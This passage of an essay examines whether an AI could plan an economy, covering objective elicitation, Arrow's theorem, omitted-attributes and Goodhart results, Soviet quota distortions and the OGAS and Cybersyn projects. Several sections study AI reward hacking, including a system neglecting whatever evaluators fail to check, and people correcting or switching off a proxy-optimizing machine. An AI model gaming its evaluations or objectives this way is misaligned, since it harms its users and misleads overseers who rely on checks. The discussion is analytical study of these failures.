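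A stranger answer implied that the official would apparently give up a percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by 123 million kroner, on a scale that ran to billions. Frisch explained that the questions had put the official in an imaginary Norway with an enormous trade deficit, where almost any improvement seemed urgent. Frisch had assumed constant weights, knowing that this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. The official may have answered sincerely, but the resulting weight would have been very wrong for a Norway with a small deficit.

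The government never used the method. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, reports that officials did not directly adopt Frisch's interviewing techniques or his models, and calls his attempts to construct numerical welfare functions "far too ambitious". Instead, each ministry drafted its own part of a national budget, and the finance ministry adjusted the parts until they fitted together. Officials later used models to compute the consequences of choices politicians were considering, but without a formula to rank those choices. This is only weak evidence against eliciting objectives, because Frisch had guessed much of the data in his models, which gave officials good reason to distrust them whatever they thought of the interviews.

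The number of questions is a more serious difficulty. With constant weights, five variables need only four chains of questions, because the other exchange rates can be worked out from those four. Twelve billion goods would need nearly 12 billion chains, or 120 billion questions at ten per chain. No official could answer them all, and Shalizi points out that a dictator is no better placed than anyone else to have real preferences over everything in an economy. Dividing the questions among the roughly 270 million people of the Soviet Union would leave fewer than 450 each, which isn't absurd. But one person's answers about coats would then have to be combined with another's about coal, and the answers would form a single objective only if everyone wanted the same things.

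When the economist Maurice Allais objected to letting the political authority decide social preferences, Frisch answered, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that he simply accepted the existence of such an authority, "whatever its nature may be". His method could therefore be used to write down the objective of a junta or a parliament. An adequate objective has to rank plans as the people affected would, and his method reflects their preferences only as well as their government does.

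### Putting it to a vote

Suppose everyone affected ranks the plans and a voting rule combines the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this cannot always work. His theorem is about a finite group of at least two voters and a list of at least three options. Each voter ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and the rankings are consistent, so anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. The rule must turn these rankings into one group ranking of the same kind. No rule can do so while meeting all four of these conditions:

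- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto:** if every voter strictly prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the group follows on every pair of options, whatever the others want.

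Majority voting can leave the optimizer with no best plan to find. Suppose there are three plans, one favouring bread, one coats and one fuel. Anna ranks them in that order. Boris prefers coats, then fuel, then bread, and Clara prefers fuel, then bread, then coats. Bread beats coats, coats beat fuel, and fuel beats bread, each by two votes to one, so whichever plan is chosen, a majority prefers one of the others.

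Voting can still work in some cases despite the theorem. In the two-good economy, suppose five people all give bread a weight of 3 but give coats weights of 2, 3.5, 4, 5 and 8. The plan of 60 bread and 20 coats beats both all-bread and all-coats by four votes to one. Whenever an odd number of voters differ only in how they value coats against bread, the majority sides with the person in the middle. Cycles become possible when people disagree about several things at once, as they would about a national plan.

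A planner could also drop the independence condition and let people score each option by how strongly they feel about it. Adding up everyone's scores always gives a consistent ranking, but somebody must decide how one person's scores compare with another's, and people gain by exaggerating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude that a coherent measure of social welfare needs collective judgements about which values to pursue, and that some people's values will lose out.

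Shalizi raises a more practical objection that would remain even if Arrow's theorem were false. Nobody can read a plan with 12 billion entries, so citizens or their representatives would have to vote on summaries and leave the planning staff to fill in the rest. If the voters choose 20 million coats, the staff must still decide how many are in children's sizes and how many go to Smolensk, and those decisions depend on values just as much as the total did. Shalizi compares the summary to a compressed file and the staff to the program that unpacks it, but the staff would have to make up most of the contents.

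This seems to me a better argument against voting on a whole plan than Arrow's theorem. Legislatures also pass short laws and leave the details to officials, and that doesn't make legislation pointless. But a minister can usually explain why a clinic went to one town instead of another, and people can complain. An optimizer needs every one of those judgements as a number before it starts. Shalizi admits to having no proof that better democratic procedures couldn't solve the problem.

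He adds that people might dislike even a plan that they had all approved and that factories carried out perfectly, because when they approved it they were only guessing what they would want. So voters would need a way to correct the objective after living with the results. He thinks nobody has proposed one that is as rich and easy to use as a market.

### Why total profit will not do

Firms seem to manage without a theory of the good life. A firm that makes towels and nappies can compare them by the money they bring in. In the notebook page *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025), Shalizi still lists the objective as one of two basic obstacles to planning, alongside scale, and observes that firms are "handed" theirs in the form of profit.

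A planner that sets the prices can't use profit in this way. At prices of 3 and 4, the bread and coats bring in 260. If the planner doubles both prices, they bring in 520, but nobody gets more bread or coats. If it raises only the price of coats to 7, the best plan becomes 50 coats and no bread, just as when it entered the wrong weight. A planner told to maximize profit therefore still chooses the weights, because the prices it sets act as weights.

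Subtracting costs doesn't help. Every good in the best plan breaks even at the shadow prices, so the total profit is zero. Shalizi's underlying point is that money is a claim on goods other people have made, so a firm can sensibly try to collect more of it, but an economy as a whole gains nothing by maximizing its claims on itself.

Profit becomes informative again if shoppers' purchases set the prices, as in Lange's scheme, but then the shoppers are supplying the objective.

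### The thousand-year calculation

All these difficulties arise before anyone runs the optimizer. Shalizi's other obstacle, scale, has changed more since 2012.

Shalizi based his estimate of a thousand years on the best guarantee then available for solving a general linear problem, under which the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. Good commercial software could handle about 12 million variables on a desktop machine in a few minutes, but Shalizi generously assumed one second. A thousand times as many variables would then take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

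Lange's method of adjusting prices did not avoid this difficulty, because computing the right prices was, as far as anyone knew, as hard as computing the plan. Cottrell and Cockshott's more hopeful figures were for an easier problem. In his reply to critics, Shalizi points out that Cockshott's 1990 procedure takes as given the desired outputs and a single recipe for each good, so it only has to add up the resources required, which is quick. It leaves out the problem Kantorovich had set out to solve, which was choosing what to make and how to make it.

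The estimate depends heavily on the power of 3.5. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as n to the power 2.37. At that rate, if a problem took one second, one with a thousand times as many variables would take about five months. This only compares growth rates, since the method relies on a form of fast matrix multiplication that is impractical on real machines. PDLP, which researchers at Google presented in 2021, is a more practical advance. It mostly multiplies matrices by vectors, so many processors can share the work without anyone first dividing the economy into separate parts, but it may need many rounds to reach a precise answer.

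Faster chips have helped less than one might expect, because Shalizi had already assumed six or eight further doublings in speed to cut the solving time to one second. But he was thinking of a desktop, and a state could use a data centre.

So a thousand years is no longer a safe estimate, but that doesn't mean the problem is solved. Samothrakis used ordinary hardware to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, around 200,000 times fewer than 12 billion, and took the consumption profiles as given. Linear methods also assume that half of a project takes half the resources. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on board, and no general method quickly solves large problems with many such fixed costs. A planner might accept a good plan instead of the best one, but it would still need weights to tell which plans were good.

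### What the objective does not mention

Even if somebody supplied 12 billion weights and everyone accepted them, the list could omit things that turn out to matter. Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply their work to AI.

No real contract states what each side must do in every possible situation. A farmer's agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't think of everything, thinking of more takes time and money, and courts can't check some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who write objectives for machines face much the same limits, and that errors in those objectives are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely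 unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

A finite objective can score every plan in every circumstance, as the formula 3x + 4y does. The trouble is that it also scores plans in circumstances its author never considered. Anything the objective doesn't mention has a weight of zero, so the optimizer will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in something the objective counts, such as one more coat. An omission in a contract, by contrast, leaves a gap, and someone can ask what the parties would have wanted.

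The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a job moving boxes across a room. The terms mention only boxes, and then a vase appears in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A human mover with the same terms walks around it, because everyone understands that customs, courts and the mover's reputation add a rule against breaking things. The written terms could be short because these were already in place.

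Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will have to draw on such outside norms too. The machine would need to be able to work out what a particular community would say about a case nobody had foreseen. They don't propose copying a list of norms into it, because norms depend too much on context. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but the patients may care very much if they believe the vase is sacred.

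This seems much less remote than it did in 2018, because a language model can now usually give the reason a mover should avoid the vase. But norms would help a planner less than they help a mover. Most communities have a rule about breaking other people's things, but none has a rule about how many coats in Smolensk are worth a tonne of coal in Omsk, which market economies leave to prices. Norms could stop a planner from doing things that almost everyone would condemn, but they would leave most of its weights undecided.

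Contract theory also offers a less demanding remedy. When people expect to learn more later, they often leave a contract incomplete on purpose and agree to renegotiate it or let a third party settle what it left open. A planner's objective could work the same way, with an office that revises the weights each year and rules on cases they don't cover. The optimizer would then not need to know what the objective omits, but the office would have to notice the omissions in time. A human mover both sees a vase in the way and decides to walk round it. In a planned economy, by contrast, a bakery manager might see that an order makes no sense, but the office would learn of it only if the manager could report the problem or refuse the order.

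## What happens when the objective leaves something out?

One thing the bread-and-coats formula, 3x + 4y, leaves out is rest, and the best plan uses all 100 units of labour.

Suppose people value rest at 1.5 per unit of labour. The plan of 60 bread and 20 coats leaves them no rest and is worth 260. A plan of 80 bread and no coats leaves 20 units of labour free, so it is worth 240 + 30 = 270, and the omission leaves people worse off by 10. If they value rest at only 0.5, then 60 bread and 20 coats is still the best plan and the omission does no harm. The dividing line is 1, the shadow price of labour. An omission does harm when people value the missing thing more than what its resources add to the score elsewhere.

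### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, and it makes four assumptions:

- People's utility is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so once the world reaches that limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum.
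- The machine's objective, called the proxy, is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, but it mentions only some of them.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest value.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled.

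The theorem doesn't cover cases without a shared limit. If the bread-and-coats economy has 40 units of energy instead of 80, the best plan is 40 coats and no bread, which takes 80 units of labour. People keep 20 units of rest, even though the objective ignores rest, because extra labour can't make anything without more energy. A planner may leave many omitted things alone, but only while using them wouldn't produce more of anything its objective counts.

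Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and the two values in each pair stay equal.

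| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy makes people better off up to the third row and worse off after that. The last step is the most wasteful, because the proxy rises by 0.14 while utility falls by almost 1.9. Someone who checked the system early on would have good evidence that the proxy worked.

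Utility stops falling at 14.14 here only because no attribute can go below zero. A second theorem gives two conditions under which full optimization will push utility below any level, however low. The first is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and the second is that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility compared with what it uses up. Bread doesn't meet this condition here because its weight is a constant 3, but real appetites probably do.

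### Correcting the proxy

One way out in the same model is for people to look at the world at regular intervals, when they can replace the proxy or switch the machine off. If they know nothing about how the machine gets its results, their safest choice is to switch it off immediately, since it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing and takes from omitted attributes only to add to counted ones.

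People then need to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility a small increase would add, divided by how much of the shared limit the increase would use. In the example, an attribute at 1 has a sensitivity of 0.5, and an attribute at 7 has a sensitivity of about 0.07. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, any small improvement in the proxy also improves people's lives. People must check the sensitivities again before the world has changed much, and stop when the sensitivities are equal, which happens when all four attributes are at 5.

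There is a stronger guarantee if the machine can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant. People then need to mention only two attributes at a time, the most and the least sensitive, and repeated corrections will lead to the best possible state, assuming that utility and the shared limit have well-behaved curves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has mentioned.

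This result is encouraging because it shows that a series of very incomplete objectives can achieve what a complete one would. But the people in the model see the whole state of the world and know how much every attribute matters, including the ones they left out. Repeated correction means they don't have to write everything down at once, but they still have to notice that diversity is falling.

They also need time to react. The guarantee covers small steps, but a linear optimizer can cut bread from the plan altogether after a tiny change in the weight on coats. A ministry that wanted the guarantee would have to limit how far each year's plan could move from the last.

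### Does harder optimization always do harm?

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimization does not always make the true result worse, and several recent papers investigate when it does.

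*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. An option might score extremely high because it is extremely good or because the error is extremely large, and the more likely explanation depends on which produces extreme values more often. Extremes are very rare in a light-tailed distribution such as height, where nobody is ten times the average, but more common in a heavy-tailed one such as wealth, where some people have many thousands of times the average. When the error has heavy tails, optimizing the measure can become useless or even harmful.

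Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, harder optimization keeps helping. When the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, each extra point on the measure adds about 0.8 points of the real goal. In a different case, with a heavy-tailed error, the expected goal falls towards zero as the required score rises. For one choice of parameters, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter. But Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed that case so that large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, and within it, lighter tails make the goal fall faster. The tails alone therefore don't determine whether harder optimization helps.

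Nobody can tell which case a national plan falls into, because measuring the error would require knowing the true objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, that the harmful case is plausibly the default, and that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. Not knowing the breaking point is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence that harm is the usual result, since the favourable cases are just as hard to rule out.

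Another approach is to restrict the policies the machine can choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Joar Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" proxies, for which no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the machine can choose from a sufficiently rich continuous range of policies, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under mild conditions.

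In the bread-and-coats economy, suppose the true weight on coats is 4 and the planner enters 4.8. Among the four corner plans, no worse plan scores higher than a better one. But once any mixture is possible, some worse plans do score higher. For example, 7 coats score 33.6 and 10 bread score 30, although people would prefer the bread by 30 to 28. This misranking is harmless because the optimizer still chooses 60 bread and 20 coats. So a proxy can be hackable without ever misleading the optimizer that uses it, but a planner that picks from a short list of tested plans has fewer ways to go wrong.

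### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score only outcomes, not how they came about, such as 3x + 4y. They ask how much information about people's preferences such an objective would need if a very capable machine optimized it and nobody could revise it. In their model, a machine that acts at random is fairly safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

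They prove that the number of bits must be at least D/p. A capable machine can bring about each outcome with some likelihood, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective. When p is low, the objective has to identify many good outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

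How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues use a scale on which the best outcome scores 1. If an acceptable result scores 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits. The objective therefore needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

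The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That is clearly false of economic plans, since 61 units of bread and 19 coats is nearly as good as 60 and 20. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes and argues that 1/p could remain just as large, but it leaves a fuller treatment to later work. For an economy, the bound is a reason to expect trouble from a fixed objective, but it doesn't show that an adequate one is unattainable.

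They also prove that a limited optimizer can do well with a poor objective. However few bits the objective may contain, under a mild condition some objective and some strength of optimization together do better than acting without information. This is like stopping at the third row of the table above, and it is similarly difficult to know when to stop.

### Targets in tonnes

Soviet factories usually received their plans as totals in tonnes, roubles or square metres. Managers' bonuses depended on meeting these targets, so managers optimized for them, though they were only a proxy for what the planners wanted.

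*Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a blog post that draws on Michael Ellman's 1973 book *Planning Problems in the USSR*, describes how planners often tracked only the tonnage of a few broad classes of steel tube, although there were thousands of types. Mills could meet a weight target most easily with thick tubes, so thin ones were always in short supply. Mills also made sheet steel too heavy for the same reason, and an order for thin sheet put their target at risk. Hauliers with targets in tonne-kilometres sent lorries on useless journeys. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about heavy chandeliers from factories with targets in tonnes and oversized sofas from factories with targets in roubles.

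The targets also discouraged new products. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* reported that the chemical industry could not replace its corroding iron pipes with plastic ones because no factory would make them. Plastic weighs less, so a factory that switched to it would have immediately fallen behind its quota.

Goods that the plan left out altogether fit the theorem most closely. If the plan did not mention frying pans or electric irons, factories tended to stop making them and to use the capacity for goods that counted toward the plan. Planners responded by adding targets for costs, wages and the assortment of goods. These targets caused new distortions, since a factory told to cut costs had a reason not to improve its product. The more targets there were, the more often they conflicted.

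Most of these cases are anecdotes, so they show the direction of the distortion better than its size. Crude targets also got results, with official steel output rising from 55 million tonnes in 1958 to 91 million in 1965, at the top of the planned range. A country very short of steel may gain a lot from a bad steel target, just as utility rose at first in the recommendation example.

Firms in market economies have the same problem. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a production worker who is paid by the piece and so has a reason to neglect the machine. A firm can reduce the problem by having someone else maintain the machine, if the two jobs can be separated.

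*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, a system divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, and evaluators check only some of them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its users want, so it puts too little effort into whatever the evaluators miss. Suppose two kinds of quality are equally valuable, evaluators check only one, and the system gives equal weight to the evaluation and to its users' wishes. If quality grows as the square root of effort, the system puts 80 per cent of its effort into the checked kind instead of the ideal 50 per cent, which lowers total value by only about 5 per cent.

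A system that shares some of its users' aims may do limited damage when its objective leaves something out. Soviet managers presumably had some professional pride, and they knew the customers who needed thin tubes. A program that only maximizes its objective has no such motives, and would put no effort into work that isn't checked.

Wang and Huang also argue that checking gets harder as a system gains tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Goods interact too. Separate targets for lamps and bulbs do not ensure that the bulbs fit the lamps, and a plan with millions of goods has trillions of pairs that might need checking.

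### When the reports are false

A planner with a perfect objective can still choose a bad plan if people give it false data. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, to get more resources, Soviet managers routinely lied about what their factories could produce.

Suppose the power station in the bread-and-coats economy reports 70 units of energy when it could supply 80. The planner chooses 40 bread and 30 coats, which is worth 240 instead of 260. The weights of 3 and 4 are right, and the plan meets the conditions on Koopmans's checklist for an optimal plan, with the same shadow prices as before, so inspecting the calculation wouldn't reveal the missing energy. A more complete objective wouldn't help either, because no weight on bread, coats or rest would correct the power station's report.

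School tests can fail in both ways. A teacher who drills pupils on the tested topics and neglects the rest is responding to an omission in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who falsified the data in 1989 by giving pupils answers to questions on a statewide test. Adding more subjects to the test would not have prevented this, because the teacher could have leaked those answers too.

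People can also mislead a planner without saying anything untrue. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, writes that almost all economic planning uses current performance to help set future targets. This practice penalizes factories for doing well, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose a manager earns 1 rouble for each unit above the target and loses 1 rouble for each unit below it. One extra unit this year earns 1 rouble. If the planners respond by keeping the target half a unit higher for the next four years, the manager loses half a rouble a year, or 2 roubles in all. The extra unit leaves the manager 1 rouble worse off overall, so it is better not to make it.

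But a manager who expects to leave after one more year loses only half a rouble by making the extra unit and comes out ahead. If each later target rises by less than a quarter of a unit, the extra unit is worth making even for a manager who stays. Planners could also promise not to raise the targets, but this is hard to believe when they have just learned that the factory can produce more.

The ratchet effect exists because a firm generally knows more than the central planner about what it can produce, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) note in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces the idea to early studies of Soviet factories and adds that it also arises in capitalist firms.

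Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A single planner might lose that protection unless it let people move between enterprises that competed for them.

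A non-agentic optimizer can create a ratchet just by treating last year's output as this year's capacity, without being suspicious or greedy. Better learning from past output could make the problem worse, because if the planner raised each later target by the full extra unit, the manager would lose 4 roubles instead of 2. Sensors in every factory could catch a manager who lies about output, but they wouldn't show how much the factory could make, which the planner needs to know.

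### Who does the correcting?

A non-agentic optimizer can't recover from either failure by itself. It can't detect a missing term from its objective or hidden capacity from its data, so somebody has to check both for errors.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people do this by watching the world and replacing the proxy, without any queries from the machine. The model assumes that these people see the true state of the world, so false reports undermine the remedy. A ministry that believes the power station's figure of 70 might blame the weights for the shortage of bread and change a good objective. To avoid this, it would have to inspect the station or give its manager a reason to be honest, and the model includes neither.

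Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual updating could avoid much of the work of specifying an objective in advance, and they list three sources for the updates. The designer could give feedback while watching the machine, the machine could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn from the environment what the designer wants. A non-agentic optimizer can use feedback from a designer. But if the machine chooses the questions, or runs trials to learn from the environment, it has the capacity for inquiry.

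These results leave open when continually updating the objective would prevent a catastrophe. The argument that the planner must be an agent also requires that people couldn't find and correct errors across a whole economy quickly enough without having the AI look for them. The omitted-attributes theorem doesn't show this, because in its model people make the corrections.

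## How did earlier planners cope with knowledge they lacked?

Real planning offices also had incomplete objectives and doubtful data, and they had no machine to look for errors. Their history is the closest thing we have to evidence about what a planner does when it lacks the knowledge it needs.

### Plywood and steel

In the earliest case, the planners lacked very little of the knowledge they needed. In the late 1930s, the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked mathematicians in Leningrad how to divide work among eight peeling machines. The machines handled five kinds of wood at different speeds, and the output had to contain the five kinds in shares of 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 per cent. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960), the English translation of a 1939 report, Kantorovich estimated that standard methods would need about a billion trials.

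Kantorovich instead gave each kind of wood a multiplier, which works like a shadow price. The planner assigns each machine the kind of wood for which its daily output times the multiplier is highest. If too little of one kind is produced, the planner raises its multiplier, and some machines are switched to it. Solving such a problem by hand took five or six hours, and checking the answer took about 15 minutes. For the Plywood Trust, the solution gave 5 per cent more output than having every machine cut the same mixture.

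Another of his examples has three excavators and three kinds of earthwork, with 20,000 cubic metres of each to move. The best division of the work takes 282 hours, and a less successful one takes 322. Under the slower plan every excavator is always busy and meets its hourly norm, so the usual indicators would not show the waste. Nobody on the site knew the better plan, though they already had the facts needed to work it out. A non-agentic optimizer is best at supplying this kind of missing knowledge.

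The state plan set the objective by fixing the mix of products. The data came from production norms, which Kantorovich said any normally run enterprise needed anyway to set wages. If an enterprise had no such data, or if the wrong materials kept arriving, he blamed "primitive mismanagement" and thought no kind of planning would help. If the calculation left out a practical detail, an engineer could adjust the plan afterwards.

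Critics also objected that much of the data was only approximate. Kantorovich answered that if you choose the larger of two eggs, it may turn out to be rotten, but if you choose the 500 largest from a box of 1,000, you will almost certainly do well overall. This is a good argument as long as large eggs are no more likely to be rotten than small ones. It fails when the errors favour the options the planner is looking for, as when a factory exaggerates its efficiency and so is more likely to be chosen.

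By the late 1960s, Soviet economists and computer scientists known as the "optimal planners" were trying to apply linear programming to whole industries. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, which relies on Michael Ellman's history of the period, describes their work on steel, where 500 producers supplied 10,000 kinds of product to about 60,000 customers. The planners had some success in deciding which mill should make what. But when their models showed that certain cement works were too inefficient or too far from their customers, officials kept the works open for political reasons.

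Administrators set the objective for the optimal planners. They assigned each commodity a value, and the models had to maximize totals based on those values, whether or not the values made sense. Data was a constant problem, and one researcher complained of spending 90 per cent of his time cleaning it. Treml recalls in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process* that economists could use only statistics that the authorities had published or approved, however distorted.

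Ordinary planners, who worked by hand into the 1960s, usually responded to missing knowledge first by leaving things out of the plan, which made the problem smaller and required no inquiry. They often balanced only the 10,000 most important commodities. If they raised the target for one good, they usually raised the targets of its direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers. Factories then stood idle because they lacked some input that nobody had planned.

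The optimal planners wanted to optimize the entire economy eventually. Their objective might have favoured books over alcohol, and industries with distant benefits over those with quick returns. These would have been the planners' preferences, and many people who drank would presumably have ranked the plans differently. The government never adopted the scheme, so nobody learned whether the planners would have tried to find out what the public preferred.

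### Quotas down, prices up

Hungarian planners had a better way of using what factories knew. According to a lecture published by ESRI, Hungarian firms had worked under compulsory production plans and fixed input quotas since 1948–49. In *Two-Level Planning* (1963), the economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták reported that economists were already using mathematical programming to draft plans for several separate industries. Kornai and Lipták wanted to coordinate such plans without collecting every industry's data in one place.

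The journal version, Kornai and Liptak's *Two-Level Planning* (1965), starts with one large linear problem for the whole economy and splits it between a centre and a number of sectors. The exchange between them goes like this:

1. The centre divides each scarce resource among the sectors as quotas.
2. Each sector works out its best plan within its quotas, and the shadow price of each resource.
3. The sectors report their shadow prices to the centre.
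4. The centre moves resources towards the sectors that report higher prices, and everyone repeats the calculation.

In the bread-and-coats economy, the centre could begin by splitting the 100 units of labour and the 80 units of energy equally between the two sectors.

| Round | Bread's quotas | Coats' quotas | Best output | Bread's prices | Coats' prices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 labour, 40 energy | 50 labour, 40 energy | 40 bread, 25 coats | Labour 0, energy 3 | Labour 2, energy 0 | 220 |
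| 2 | 50 labour, 54 energy | 50 labour, 26 energy | 50 bread, 25 coats | Labour 3, energy 0 | Labour 2, energy 0 | 250 |
| 3 | 55 labour, 54 energy | 45 labour, 26 energy | 54 bread, 22.5 coats | Labour 0, energy 3 | Labour 2, energy 0 | 252 |

After the first round, the centre moves 14 units of energy to the bakers, who are short of it. The bakers then run short of labour, which is worth 3 to them and 2 to the coat makers, so the centre moves 5 units of labour to the bakers. If it had moved 10, the score would have fallen to 242, because a shadow price is right only for small changes. Kornai and Lipták dealt with such overshooting by treating the exchange as a game in which each side responds to the average of the other's earlier moves. The averages approach the best plan, in which the bakers have 60 units of labour and 60 of energy. There, both sectors can value labour at 1 and energy at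 2.

The centre never learns how to make bread, and nobody has to bake any during the exchange, because all the rounds take place on paper. Lange's board would instead have set real prices and waited for shortages to appear. *Planned Economies* summarizes a related scheme by Martin Weitzman, in which the centre sends out production targets and a firm that cannot meet its target replies with one it could meet.

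This result shows that an optimizer can use dispersed knowledge without inquiry, which is important for the argument that a planner must become an agent. The centre only responds to the latest reports, as a calculator could.

But the centre learns only about production from this method. It still has to supply the weights, and the exchange gives it no reason to reconsider them. The method also relies on honest reports, although a sector can get more energy by overstating what energy is worth to it. Firms are unlikely to report honestly if they expect the state to cover their losses. Kornai later explained the chronic shortages of socialist economies partly by this expectation, which left firms little reason to limit what they asked for.

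### The network nobody would fund

One way to cope with missing data is to build better channels for it. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a national computer network that became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. According to Longterm Wiki, it was planned to have one centre in Moscow, 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals. In the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes it as a network for managing "all the information flows in the command economy".

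OGAS would have changed the data and speed of planning far more than its objective. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, state plans would still have determined economic decisions, and computer models would have helped planners make those decisions faster. Glushkov wanted the models to predict where supply and demand would balance.

He took the proposal to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. According to New East Digital Archive, the two most powerful men in the country, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, had promised him support, but the Politburo refused to fund the network. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* blames the cost, which it puts at over a trillion of today's dollars. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, which quotes Peters, points to the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, whose ministry was a rival of the Central Statistical Administration. These explanations can both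 be true, since a finance minister who wants to stop a rival's project is likely to object to its cost.

Historians of the episode emphasize the rivalry. Slava Gerovitch followed several such proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies", according to the abstract of his article in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*. The publisher's summary of Peters's book at the MIT Press Bookstore attributes the failure to unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, and contrasts this with the capitalists, who "behaved like socialists" in the race to build networks.

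In a declassified report on Soviet management systems, the CIA expected factory managers to resist more integrated networks, because tight integration "leaves little room for error or obfuscation". Lower-level managers might also fear that a network would put them more firmly under central control.

### Chile's telex machines

Chile built part of what Glushkov had only proposed. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, had brought 68 of the country's most important industries and all the major mining firms under state control. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Eden Medina recounts how they designed a system around one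 shared mainframe and a network of telex machines, including 400 that had been in storage since the 1960s.

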